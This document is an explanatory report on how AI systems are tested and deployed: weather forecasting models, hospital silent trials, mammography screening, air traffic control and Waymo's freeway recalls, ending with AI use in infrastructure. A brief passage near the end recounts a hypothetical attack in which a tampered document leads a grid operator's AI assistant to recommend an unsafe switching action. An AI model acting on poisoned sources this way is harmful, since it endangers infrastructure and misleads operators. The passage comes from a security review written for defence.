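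The developers had some reason to persist with FV3, which had improved a great deal. Jirak and colleagues called its progress "a true worst-to-first story" because an older FV3 model was the weakest member of HREF, while the main RRFS forecast was among the best performers. The near-equal ratings of 2022 must also have encouraged the team. But the team could not learn from better ratings whether the remaining fault was fixable. They needed to compare FV3 with a rival core that had similar physics and the same starting data, and one spring experiment gave a fairly clear answer. MPAS could run over a limited region from 2018, so NOAA could perhaps have arranged that comparison soon after the 2021 warning, before spending two more years adjusting FV3.

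## How were AI weather models brought into service?

Forecasters tested the RRFS and its forerunners for more than eight years before it replaced other regional models. AI weather models reached full service much faster. ECMWF ran its first as an experiment for 16 months. The US National Weather Service launched three on the same day, about seven months after NOAA began running demonstration systems. Both agencies could move quickly partly because they kept their physics-based models running alongside the new ones.

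### ECMWF's first AI models

ECMWF began running AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, in October 2023. It ran the model four times a day and published the output, so anyone could score the forecasts. But the version that went into service on 25 February 2025 was new. ECMWF's *Webinar* (2025) had presented it to users six days earlier. It had extra outputs, such as soil moisture, snowfall and the wind 100 metres above the ground. The earlier run was therefore good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the new version.

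The experiment exposed faults that the developers could fix. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, report that the experimental version often predicted negative rainfall, which staff set to zero afterwards. It also predicted drizzle too often and heavy rain too rarely, and sometimes predicted more rain from showers than rain in total. In the new version, the network's last step turns any negative rainfall into zero, and the network predicts showers as a fraction of total rainfall. The first change also makes rain easier to learn, because any negative number now counts as dry and the network does not have to produce exactly zero. Rainfall scores improved by up to 12%.

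The new version also introduced a fault: at certain grid points, it forecast rain day after day under clear skies. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* mentions one such place in the Fens of eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. Training had given soil moisture too much weight, and the network had learned a false link between wet soil and rain. The fault would barely change a global average because it affected only a few of the hundreds of thousands of grid points.

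To correct this, the developers cut the weight of soil moisture by a factor of 100 and retrained the model, because editing a line of code could not fix it. ECMWF describes the retrained model as having equivalent but not identical skill and bias. When NCEP corrected a wind direction error in one set of output from the NAM, a physics-based model, it could leave the rest of the model alone. Retraining an AI model, however, may slightly change every number in the forecast, so the centre has to verify all of them again.

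The repaired model, version 1.1, went into service on 31 July 2025. ECMWF withdrew it the next day because of a fault in the metadata, the labels that other software uses to identify what each file contains. ECMWF went back to the earlier version, fixed the labels, set up a parallel test run and reintroduced version 1.1 on 27 August. The fallback worked within a day, but it left users with the false rain for almost four more weeks. The metadata fault had nothing to do with AI, and a parallel run with users' own software should catch such mistakes before the switch.

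ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, entered service on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts on a grid of about 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, false patterns can appear under high ground such as the Andes in forecasts beyond ten days. The ensemble's forecasts also spread too widely on average, which makes the weather look less predictable than it is. The RRFS ensemble's forecasts spread too little.

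### Three US models in one day

On 17 December 2025, NCEP put three AI-based systems into service. The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) makes a single forecast, and the Artificial Intelligence Global Ensemble Forecast System (AIGEFS) makes 31. The Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS) combines those 31 with the 31 forecasts of the physics-based ensemble, GEFS.

*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that NOAA built AIGFS by taking GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, and training it further on NOAA's own analyses and on ECMWF data. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based GFS. The AI ensemble uses about 9% of the resources that GEFS needs at the same resolution.

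In tests before the launch, the hybrid was better than either of its components for all the main atmospheric fields, probably because physics-based and AI models make different kinds of errors, which partly cancel when the models are combined. The AI ensemble's skill on its own is less clear. Wang and colleagues rated it as comparable to GEFS, while NCEP now says it provides an extra day of useful forecasts.

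AIGFS predicted hurricane tracks significantly better than the GFS five to six days ahead in the North Atlantic and the north-western Pacific, but its intensity forecasts were somewhat worse. NOAA acknowledged the weaker intensity forecasts in its launch announcement, which WeatherNation reprinted as *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, and promised that later versions would address the problem.

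### Adding a model and replacing one

Under NCEP's 2007 criteria, an upgrade could not substantially degrade any other field in the service. AIGFS forecasts hurricane intensity less accurately than the GFS, which might have been enough to stop it from replacing the GFS. Because both models are running, a forecaster can take a storm's track from AIGFS and its strength from the GFS or a specialised hurricane model.

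Adding a model with a known weakness works only if users know which model to trust for what. The centre therefore has to publish the weakness, as NOAA did with AIGFS, and keep the old model running. The National Weather Service would not keep the NAM running for even one winter, but AIGFS needs so little computing power that it can run beside the GFS for years.

The argument is weaker for users who take all their data from one model, as many automated systems do. If their operators switch to AIGFS for its better track forecasts, they also get its worse intensity forecasts. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the hybrid predicted hurricane intensity less well than GEFS, even though half of its forecasts come from GEFS. Users who switch from GEFS to the hybrid for its better temperature forecasts could easily miss this.

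An added model can also become a replacement without anyone deciding that it should. If most users come to rely on the AI model, keeping the old one will look like a waste of money. The centre would then need to test the AI model against the stricter standard for a replacement, because years of service alongside the old model would not show that it meets that standard. ECMWF has no plans for a replacement yet. Its *Newsletter No 187* (2026) gives the objective as combining the strengths of the two kinds of model, not replacing the physics-based one.

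Later versions of the AI models replaced earlier ones, so users who preferred an old version could not keep it. AIFS version 2 replaced version 1, and AIGFS version 1.1 replaced version 1.0.

### Why the hurricanes were too weak

AIGFS version 1.0 was trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a hurricane will bring winds of 100 knots to one of two towns and 20 knots to the other and, given the model's input, each town is equally likely to get the stronger winds. A forecast of 100 knots for one town and 20 for the other is right half the time. When it is wrong, it misses by 80 knots in both towns, for a total squared error of 12,800, so the average over many such storms is 6,400. A forecast of 60 knots for both towns always misses by 40 knots in each, for a total of 3,200. The blurred forecast has half the average squared error, but it never predicts hurricane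 winds, which start at 64 knots.

The sharp forecast is wrong in both towns, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Blurring increases with time because the uncertainty grows. Blurring does much less harm to track forecasts, because the middle of a storm's possible positions is a sensible forecast of where it will be.

ECMWF's AI model had the same trouble in the 2025 hurricane season. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), it predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model but was "a total flop" on intensity. Squared error was one cause, and another was the spacing of the AI model's grid points, which are about 28 km apart, too far to represent the strongest winds near the centre of a hurricane.

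The National Weather Service addressed the problem in AIGFS version 1.1, which entered service on 27 July 2026. The developers replaced the loss function, the formula that training minimises. The new one uses spherical harmonics, which describe a global map as a sum of patterns ranging from planet-wide to small. This kind of loss function can apply separate penalties for too little small-scale detail and for detail in the wrong place.

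The new formula also uses wind speed and direction instead of the west–east and south–north components of the wind. This probably helps near a storm's centre. If a hurricane may pass just north or south of a town, the town will get either a strong west or a strong east wind. Averaging the components of these two winds gives calm, although their average speed is high.

The developers also trained the model on four years of US analyses, and on its own forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. The National Weather Service announced better forecasts of hurricane intensity and rainfall, and less blurring, but gave no figures. NOAA is more specific in its change log, where it describes the intensity forecasts as "now comparable to the GFS forecast". But the log lists the new loss function under version 1.0, which conflicts with both the launch announcement and the July notice. NOAA probably mixed up the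 two versions in the log.

ECMWF made a similar choice for AIFS Single version 2. Chantry and colleagues accepted slightly worse squared-error scores in return for a sharper forecast, which they considered more useful. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, adds that the model now simulates the rising and sinking air of the tropics with realistic strength, though this did not directly improve its scores. A strict rule that squared error must never rise would have blocked these improvements. Such a rule is especially risky for AI models because many of them were trained to minimise squared error.

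### Two late announcements

The National Weather Service opened public verification pages for the three US systems on 17 June 2026, exactly six months after they entered service. It announced version 1.1 on the afternoon of the switch. Neither date proves that the agency skipped a test, though both look bad.

The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) describes pages added to an existing scoring system. NOAA staff had written technical reports on the models before the launch, and Wang and colleagues promised a fuller review at a meeting a few weeks later. So the developers had measured the models' skill, but for the first six months outsiders had no official page to track it and would have had to calculate scores themselves from the published forecasts.

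Late notice is a more serious shortcoming. Forecasters had spent half a year learning that AIGFS underestimated hurricane strength. That bias changed on 27 July, during the hurricane season, with no public notice beforehand. A forecaster who still added a few knots out of habit could have made the forecast too strong.

Users probably also had short notice of the December launch. NCEP lists the announcement as notice 25-89, and the agency issued notice 25-84, *Termination of UKMET Data on the Satellite Broadcast Network* (2025), on 4 December. If it numbers its notices in order, users had less than two weeks' notice. The 30-day rule may not cover a launch that only adds data, but the agency gave 30 days' notice of another new system that month in *Implementation of the Domestic Aviation Forecast System (DAFS) v1.0* (2025).

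### Google's model at the National Hurricane Center

The National Hurricane Center, which issues the official US hurricane forecasts, introduced AI more gradually. It worked with Google DeepMind on a new AI hurricane model and used it experimentally during the 2025 season. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the centre and its partners verified and tested the AI tools before using any of them in decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they began to consult the new models alongside the old ones. A forecaster still writes every official forecast and can ignore the AI.

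The centre checks its own forecasts against the models after each season. For tracks, it measures skill as

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

where e_f is the average error of the forecast and e_b is that of a simple statistical model that uses only past storms and the storm's recent behaviour. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official track forecasts reached a skill of 72% at 48 hours, so their errors were 28% as large as those of the simple model.

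Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the average of Google's ensemble slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. No other model in the comparison did so, and the US GFS was among the least skilful. Google's model also excelled in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. Human forecasters did better than the models at predicting when storms would strengthen rapidly.

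These results are a little hard to reconcile with Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. He probably meant overall performance, including how consistent successive forecasts are. The forecasters could also see Google's forecasts before making their own, so the comparison doesn't test people against AI.

The comparison uses a small sample of storms. The centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 named storms, and the comparison leaves out the first two because Google's model was not yet available. NOAA rated Google's model the best individual model for the track of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October. Hogsett said that AI models picked up the storm's likely track and intensity very early, but he warned against judging a model by one storm and noted that the older models did better in other cases.

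The second season makes luck a less likely explanation. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, showing that Google's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the central Pacific up to 6 September 2026.

In the first season, reliability was a concern as well as accuracy. Cangialosi and colleagues note that many AI systems were still under development and that some did not reliably deliver forecasts on time. Their main comparison includes only models that were available for at least two-thirds of the forecasts. This rule is sensible because a model is of little use if its forecast is missing when a hurricane approaches.

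### China's Fengqing

China put its own AI ensemble, Fengqing version 1.0, into national service in October 2026 after it passed an operational review. The National Meteorological Centre led the work with universities and research institutes. The developers say that its forecasts remain useful for up to 11 days and that it beats ECMWF's latest AI ensemble on several core measures. These details come from IT之家's *我国首个全自主可控气象AI集合预报系统“风清”正式投入业务运行* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Hong Kong newspaper report, which gives no scores, test period or account of the review. The developers' claims may well be true, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for the hurricane results, which rest on a published method and a named set of storms.

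### Monitoring after the switch

Centres score AI models every day, as they do physics-based ones. NCEP's new pages compare the US models with both observations and analyses. Using both is important for an AI model because analyses provide its starting point and much of its training data. A model can score well against an analysis partly because it has learned the analysis's errors.

Scores miss some problems, so ECMWF also asks users to report problems through its support portal. In 2025, a user in a member state reported that the physics-based model was predicting far too much rain. ECMWF staff found that the model tended to do this when the air near the ground was dry. In May 2026, they added a measure of dryness to the statistical product that corrects the model's rainfall.

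ECMWF publishes the faults it knows about and what it is doing about them. For AIFS Single, these include forecasts of rain without cloud and persistent errors in predicted sunlight over the Horn of Africa. It greys out old faults instead of deleting them, because researchers who use archived forecasts still need to know about them.

Monitoring a learned model leads to retraining more often than to a small repair. Moldovan and colleagues found that most of the improvement in AIFS Single's upper-air forecasts came from additional training data, and they recommend frequent updates. But each update replaces the model, so the centre and its users have to test it again.

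### When the system upstream changes

An AI weather model's forecasts can also get worse when the model itself hasn't changed, because the data it starts from can change. At ECMWF and NCEP, the AI models start from an analysis produced by a physics-based system, and they have learned what such an analysis normally looks like. ECMWF (2026) calls its physics-based analysis critical to all AI forecast systems and says that AI systems that work without one are not yet operationally proven.

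In the May 2026 upgrade, for example, ECMWF improved how its physics-based system represents snow on sea ice and the exchange between ocean and atmosphere, which changed the near-surface temperatures in the analysis. When Clare and colleagues started the old AI model from the new analysis, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. The new analysis was more realistic, but the AI model had not been trained on data like it.

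Chantry and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the model. In the first, they finished the training with only the few months of data from the new system. Depending on how fast they set the model to learn, it either fitted those data too closely or failed to learn the new patterns. The second way, mixing the new data with older operational data, worked better.

The new data covered mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024, so the model was trained on only one month of Arctic winter with the improved sea ice. This is probably why it still performed poorly there. ECMWF's evaluation ran from January to March 2026, a season for which the model had little of the new data, so the weakness showed up before the switch. The seasonal timing had been less favorable for the developers of GFS version 15. ECMWF plans to use more data from the new system, covering more of the year, for AIFS version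 3.

Part of the Arctic loss may also come from how ECMWF measured it. Chantry and colleagues scored the new model against the new analysis and the old model against the old one, so the reference changed along with the model. When they compared the forecasts with observations instead, the losses were smaller, and the AI ensemble still generally predicted Arctic temperatures better than the new physics-based system did.

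ECMWF accounted for this dependence in its parallel run by running two complete chains, one with the old physics-based system feeding the old AI models and one with the new system feeding the new models. Testing the new AI model on the old analysis would not have revealed the problem.

An upstream change can be harder to spot if the data keep their old name. In the same upgrade, ECMWF moved some of the rain and snow, ordinarily 40%, from the part of the model that handles showers to the part that handles widespread rain. The output field was still called "convective precipitation", but it no longer meant quite the same thing. Staff had to restructure ECMWF's rainfall correction, which had relied heavily on that field. A user with a similar tool who checked only that the files arrived and opened correctly would have missed the change.

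Users may not hear about a change in time. In May 2025, ECMWF made an emergency fix to the soil moisture fields in its physics-based forecasts and later apologised for not telling users sooner. It is unclear whether this affected the AI model, which also uses soil moisture.

The National Weather Service faces the same problem with version 17 of the GFS. AIGFS version 1.1 was trained on four years of analyses, probably all from version 16. The July 2026 notice for AIGFS version 1.1 does not mention any tests with version 17, although the agency was then planning to introduce version 17 in October. If the new analyses differ from the old ones as much as ECMWF's did, the agency will have to retrain its AI models and introduce them on the same day as version 17, or accept worse AI forecasts until the retrained models are in use.

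## How do hospitals, air traffic control and driverless taxis trial AI?

A weather centre can do most of its testing before anyone relies on a new model, because the model's predictions don't affect the weather. Hospitals, air traffic control centres and driverless taxi companies can also run an AI in the background for a while. But they want the AI to change what happens to a patient, an aircraft or a passenger, and they can't fully test those changes until they let the AI make them.

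### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial, the hospital version of shadow mode, can expose faults that tests on past patients missed. *The silent trial* (2022) reports on a tool that predicts whether an obstruction is the cause of an infant's swollen kidney. The tool's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. The AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance.

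The developers found that the live patients differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the tool scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have received worthless advice from a tool with an excellent test score.

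*AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials, in which nobody acts on the tool's output, to see how the tool performs given the ordinary differences between its training data and real patients. Nobody acts on the output, so a silent trial cannot show whether patients do better with the tool. It usually has to use an outcome that staff can observe soon and that is only correlated with the patient's later health. It also doesn't test how doctors respond to the tool, including whether they trust it too much or ignore it. Without formal guidance, hospitals largely decide for themselves what to measure.

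Even accuracy can be hard to establish. Suppose a silent tool flags 100 patients, and doctors, who cannot see the flags, happen to investigate 40 of them and find the disease in 30. Nobody knows how many of the other 60 are ill, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Forecasters rarely have this problem, because rain gauges record rainfall whether or not anyone predicted it. Hospitals also face the ethical question of whether to tell doctors when the tool flags a probable cancer they have missed. Telling them ends the silent trial for that patient.

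### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can measure what happens when doctors use the tool. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports on one such trial, with about 106,000 women in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups of nearly equal size. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

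The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. The share of cancers that screening catches, called its sensitivity, is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

| | With AI | Without AI |
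|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had planned a non-inferiority test, which required ruling out an increase of more than 20%, and AI passed narrowly. So the trial is good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse, but it does not prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

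The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that doctors can now treat earlier, which would benefit patients. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can distinguish between these two groups.

A silent trial on the same women could have measured how many cancers the AI flagged, but not whether one radiologist with the AI's help would do as well as two without it, because that depends on how the radiologist uses the AI's marks. If a hospital introduced AI and compared its results with the previous year's, any difference could also come from changes in the patients, equipment or staff. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their results must come from the AI procedure or from chance.

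The drawback was that tens of thousands of women had only one radiologist read their mammogram before anyone knew whether this was safe. The researchers limited the risk with a planned check partway through, and Lång and colleagues reported the results for the first 80,000 women in 2023. The minimum was three detected cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI group had reached 6.1. Weather centres use the same kind of go/no-go criterion, but here a bad result would have meant that some women had already received worse care.

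### Air traffic control

Trials of AI controllers have not come as far. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic control. Its AI agents practise tactical control, which means giving aircraft the headings, heights and speeds that keep them safely apart. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which the project published in January, lists a live shadow trial as a future aim. The project expects this trial to be the first in the world. It would cover one sector, a block of airspace handled by a small team of controllers. The project also plans trials with several agents working across several sectors.

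Shadow mode tests less in air traffic control than in a hospital. Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same height. The human controller turns one of them, while the AI would have told the other to climb. The pilots hear only the human, so a minute later the AI is working from traffic that its own plan would not have produced. The live traffic can't show how the AI's first instruction would have turned out.

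The project needs a simulation to carry out such a plan. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulation of the airspace handled by controllers at the London Area Control Centre. The simulation combines real surveillance data, flight plans, sector boundaries, coordination procedures and weather with a learned model of how aircraft perform. The model is probabilistic because two aircraft can respond differently to the same instruction. If every simulated aircraft climbed at the average rate, an agent that left just enough room for an average climb would pass the test, but it could cause a near miss when a heavily loaded aircraft climbed slowly.

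Such a test is only as good as the simulation, so the project also checks how closely the simulation matches real traffic. A live shadow trial would still be useful, because it would show whether the agent can cope with real data feeds and unusual traffic, and decide in time.

The right answer is also hard to define. It may be safe either to turn one aircraft or to climb the other, and two experienced controllers may choose differently. Scoring the AI on agreement with the human would penalise good alternatives and reward copying mediocre decisions. Project Bluebird combines numerical measures with exercises in which people assess the agent's competence. Its assessment framework draws on the basic course that trainee controllers take at NATS's college. An examiner can accept either solution and still fail an agent that acts too late or leaves no fallback if a pilot does not respond.

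This is a sensible approach, but NATS designed the course for people. An examiner who watches a trainee handle 20 exercises well can infer a lot about how the trainee will handle the next one, because people tend to fail in familiar ways. An AI could pass the same exercises and then make a mistake that no trainee would make. The exercises are also far too few to measure rare failures, so a pass would justify moving to the next stage but wouldn't prove that the agent is safe.

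### How Waymo expands

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, exposes people to its cars gradually by controlling where the cars go, how fast they drive and whether a human is on board to take over. It does this because it cannot learn much about passengers or traffic from a car that only observes.

In a new city, Waymo first runs its self-driving cars with a trained specialist inside. It then removes the specialist but carries only employees, later admits people from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to everyone. Waymo says it opened to everyone in Houston and Dallas in August 2026, about six months after the first public rides and after more than 100,000 people in each city had used the service. When Waymo introduces a new vehicle, it returns to an earlier stage. In July, it was preparing to carry employees without a specialist in four more cities,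 while its new Hyundai cars still had a specialist on board.

Waymo introduced driverless trips on freeways later than on city streets, because at higher speeds the car has less time to react and a crash does more harm. *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced Waymo's first freeway trips without a specialist, for employees in Phoenix. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that employees and their guests rode on freeways for more than a year before the public did. In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway trips to a growing number of riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (*Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025).

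California also requires two approvals. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and under what conditions the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers. The DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Waymo submitted an updated passenger safety plan for that area in its *Advice Letter 0004*, which CPUC (2026) approved on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV.

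### A good average and a closed lane

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected at the human rate. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%.

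Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used legally required crash reports and published the data for others to check. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, they had more. The study counted minor crashes as well as those causing injuries and covered an earlier period, so its results are compatible with Waymo's.

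The record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo leaves them out of the human crash rate that it uses for comparison. The total also combines many versions of the software. In late 2025, Waymo issued a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to software released between August and November of that year, so the millions of miles driven before August could not have revealed it. (NHTSA is the federal road safety regulator.)

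The freeway trouble began in April 2026, and Waymo describes it in another filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six cases in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

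Waymo decided on a recall in June and began installing new software on 16 June. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of the 3,871 affected vehicles received the update. They were still off Bay Area freeways at the end of July, when Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that they would be back within days.

The repair did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In early November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that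 an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" where construction workers were present. The department also noted that the new incidents had followed Waymo's earlier corrections.

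Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, so they would not have changed its injury figures. Even if the 13 incidents in April and May had each led to an injury crash, the total by June would have risen only from about 182 to 195, and the reduction would still have been 81%. Similarly, the snow fault in version 15 of the GFS did not show up in the headline score because it affected a small part of what the score covered.

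Waymo had years of experience with freeway driving, but closures make up a small part of that driving. The employee rides may have encountered too few closures to reveal the problem, or specialists may have taken over before the car made its mistake. Public service then brought many more cars and trips. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day, probably because they ran similar software and met similar conditions. A large fleet finds rare faults faster than a single car would, but it can also repeat a fault several times before anyone steps in.

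### Taking back one part of the service

The DMV's order did not apply to city streets, where the cars kept running. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these three cities and the two Californian areas as the only places where Waymo had offered freeway rides. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. Waymo had no fix yet, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected in software.

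This partial rollback works because a freeway is easy to define and avoid. The car can take another route, though the passenger arrives later. Waymo could not have banned only the construction zones, since the cars' failure to recognise them was part of the problem, so it had to give up a much larger set of roads that it could reliably identify. Waymo responded similarly to a fault involving flooded roads. According to NHTSA, by 20 April 2026 it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

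A partial rollback can also restore supervision. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. KQED reports that California's order also covers testing, which probably means testing without a human driver.

Waymo's own committee imposed the restrictions in May, and the company began to lift them on 25 June, nine days after the first software update. The company must now convince the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no date for a decision. Having an outside body decide is an improvement after a repair that failed, but "reliably" needs a numerical definition. Even if the cars handled 100 closures in a row without a mistake, a failure rate of about 3% would still be plausible.

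Under rules that California's DMV adopted in 2026, emergency officials can electronically order a driverless-car company to move its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Exposure, stopping and truth

| | Hospitals | Air traffic control | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed at first | Patients' data, but not their treatment | Nobody, in simulation or shadow mode | The specialist and other road users |
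| Exposed later | Patients in the AI group of a randomised trial | Aircraft, if the AI ever gives live instructions | Employees, then invited riders, then the public |
| Who can stop the trial | The researchers, the hospital or an ethics committee | The air traffic service or its regulator | The company, state and federal regulators, and emergency officials locally |
| What counts as the truth | Later diagnoses, compared with a control group | Safe separation, plus examiners' judgement | Crashes per mile, plus breaches of traffic rules |
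| When it is known | After months or years | Within minutes, but only for instructions that pilots follow | At once for a crash, after millions of miles for a rate |

Driverless taxi trials expose outsiders earlier than trials in hospitals or air traffic control. A road worker behind a line of cones takes part in the trial without having agreed to it and cannot switch the car off. The power to stop the trial therefore matters more than in a hospital, where a doctor can overrule the tool for one patient while the trial continues. Stopping also has to happen quickly. The Field Safety Committee acted the day after the May incidents, but by then seven cars had driven into the construction area.

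The choice of outcomes used to judge the AI matters just as much. If the mammography researchers had counted only the cancers found at screening, the result would have looked better than the evidence on interval cancers justifies. Waymo's cars would still be on the freeways if California had judged them only by their crashes.

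## How is frontier AI being introduced into critical infrastructure now?

Frontier AI has mostly reached power, water and telecommunications companies without anyone choosing to put it on trial. Employees opened a chatbot in a browser, or a supplier added one to software the company already used. Hospitals and driverless taxi companies, by contrast, chose the AI systems they put on trial, and each of those systems does one job.

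### Office work, advice and control

In office work, the AI drafts a report or summarises a regulation. When advising an operator, it suggests which fault to look for or which switch to open. In direct control, it operates the equipment itself.

Office work is by far the best-documented use of frontier AI in critical infrastructure. For example, Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that it was installing a generative AI tool at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, to help staff search technical documents. Staff still read the documents and decide what to do.

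There is much less evidence about AI used for advice. *SoK*, a review of security risks (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical grid operator that uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The example shows how easily advice can turn into control. An attacker tampers with one of the documents the assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. A human operator who is tired and short of time carries it out, and is formally the one who made the decision.

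Public evidence of frontier models directly controlling infrastructure is very hard to find. Waymo's software controls vehicles, but Waymo built it for driving. The survey of AI agents described earlier found only six pilot deployments in health care.

Accounts of the pace of adoption differ. Thapa and colleagues write that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than they are learning to check it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, a team that includes all five people who wrote *SoK*, call formal adoption cautious and tightly controlled. Both can be right if much of the use is informal. Neither paper counts deployments, so how many control rooms take advice from a frontier model remains unknown.

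### Use that nobody approved

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten operators were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. The researchers asked how staff were using AI tools that their organisation had not approved, and how the organisation was responding.

Only one organisation reported no such use, and it had blocked the tools early. An interviewee at another organisation said "close to 80 or 90%" of staff used them. Staff mostly used ChatGPT and similar chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and help with code. They often kept using these after their employer provided an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. A few built their own AI search systems, and managers learned of these only when the builders wanted to share them.

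The known harm was small. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots, and one organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees knew of no unapproved agents and no safety-critical use.

That last finding is reassuring, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The interviewees were mostly senior people describing what their staff did, and several said they could not see what happened on personal phones. They were also recruited through professional networks, so the results are a poor guide to the exact share of operators affected, though the true share is probably not low.

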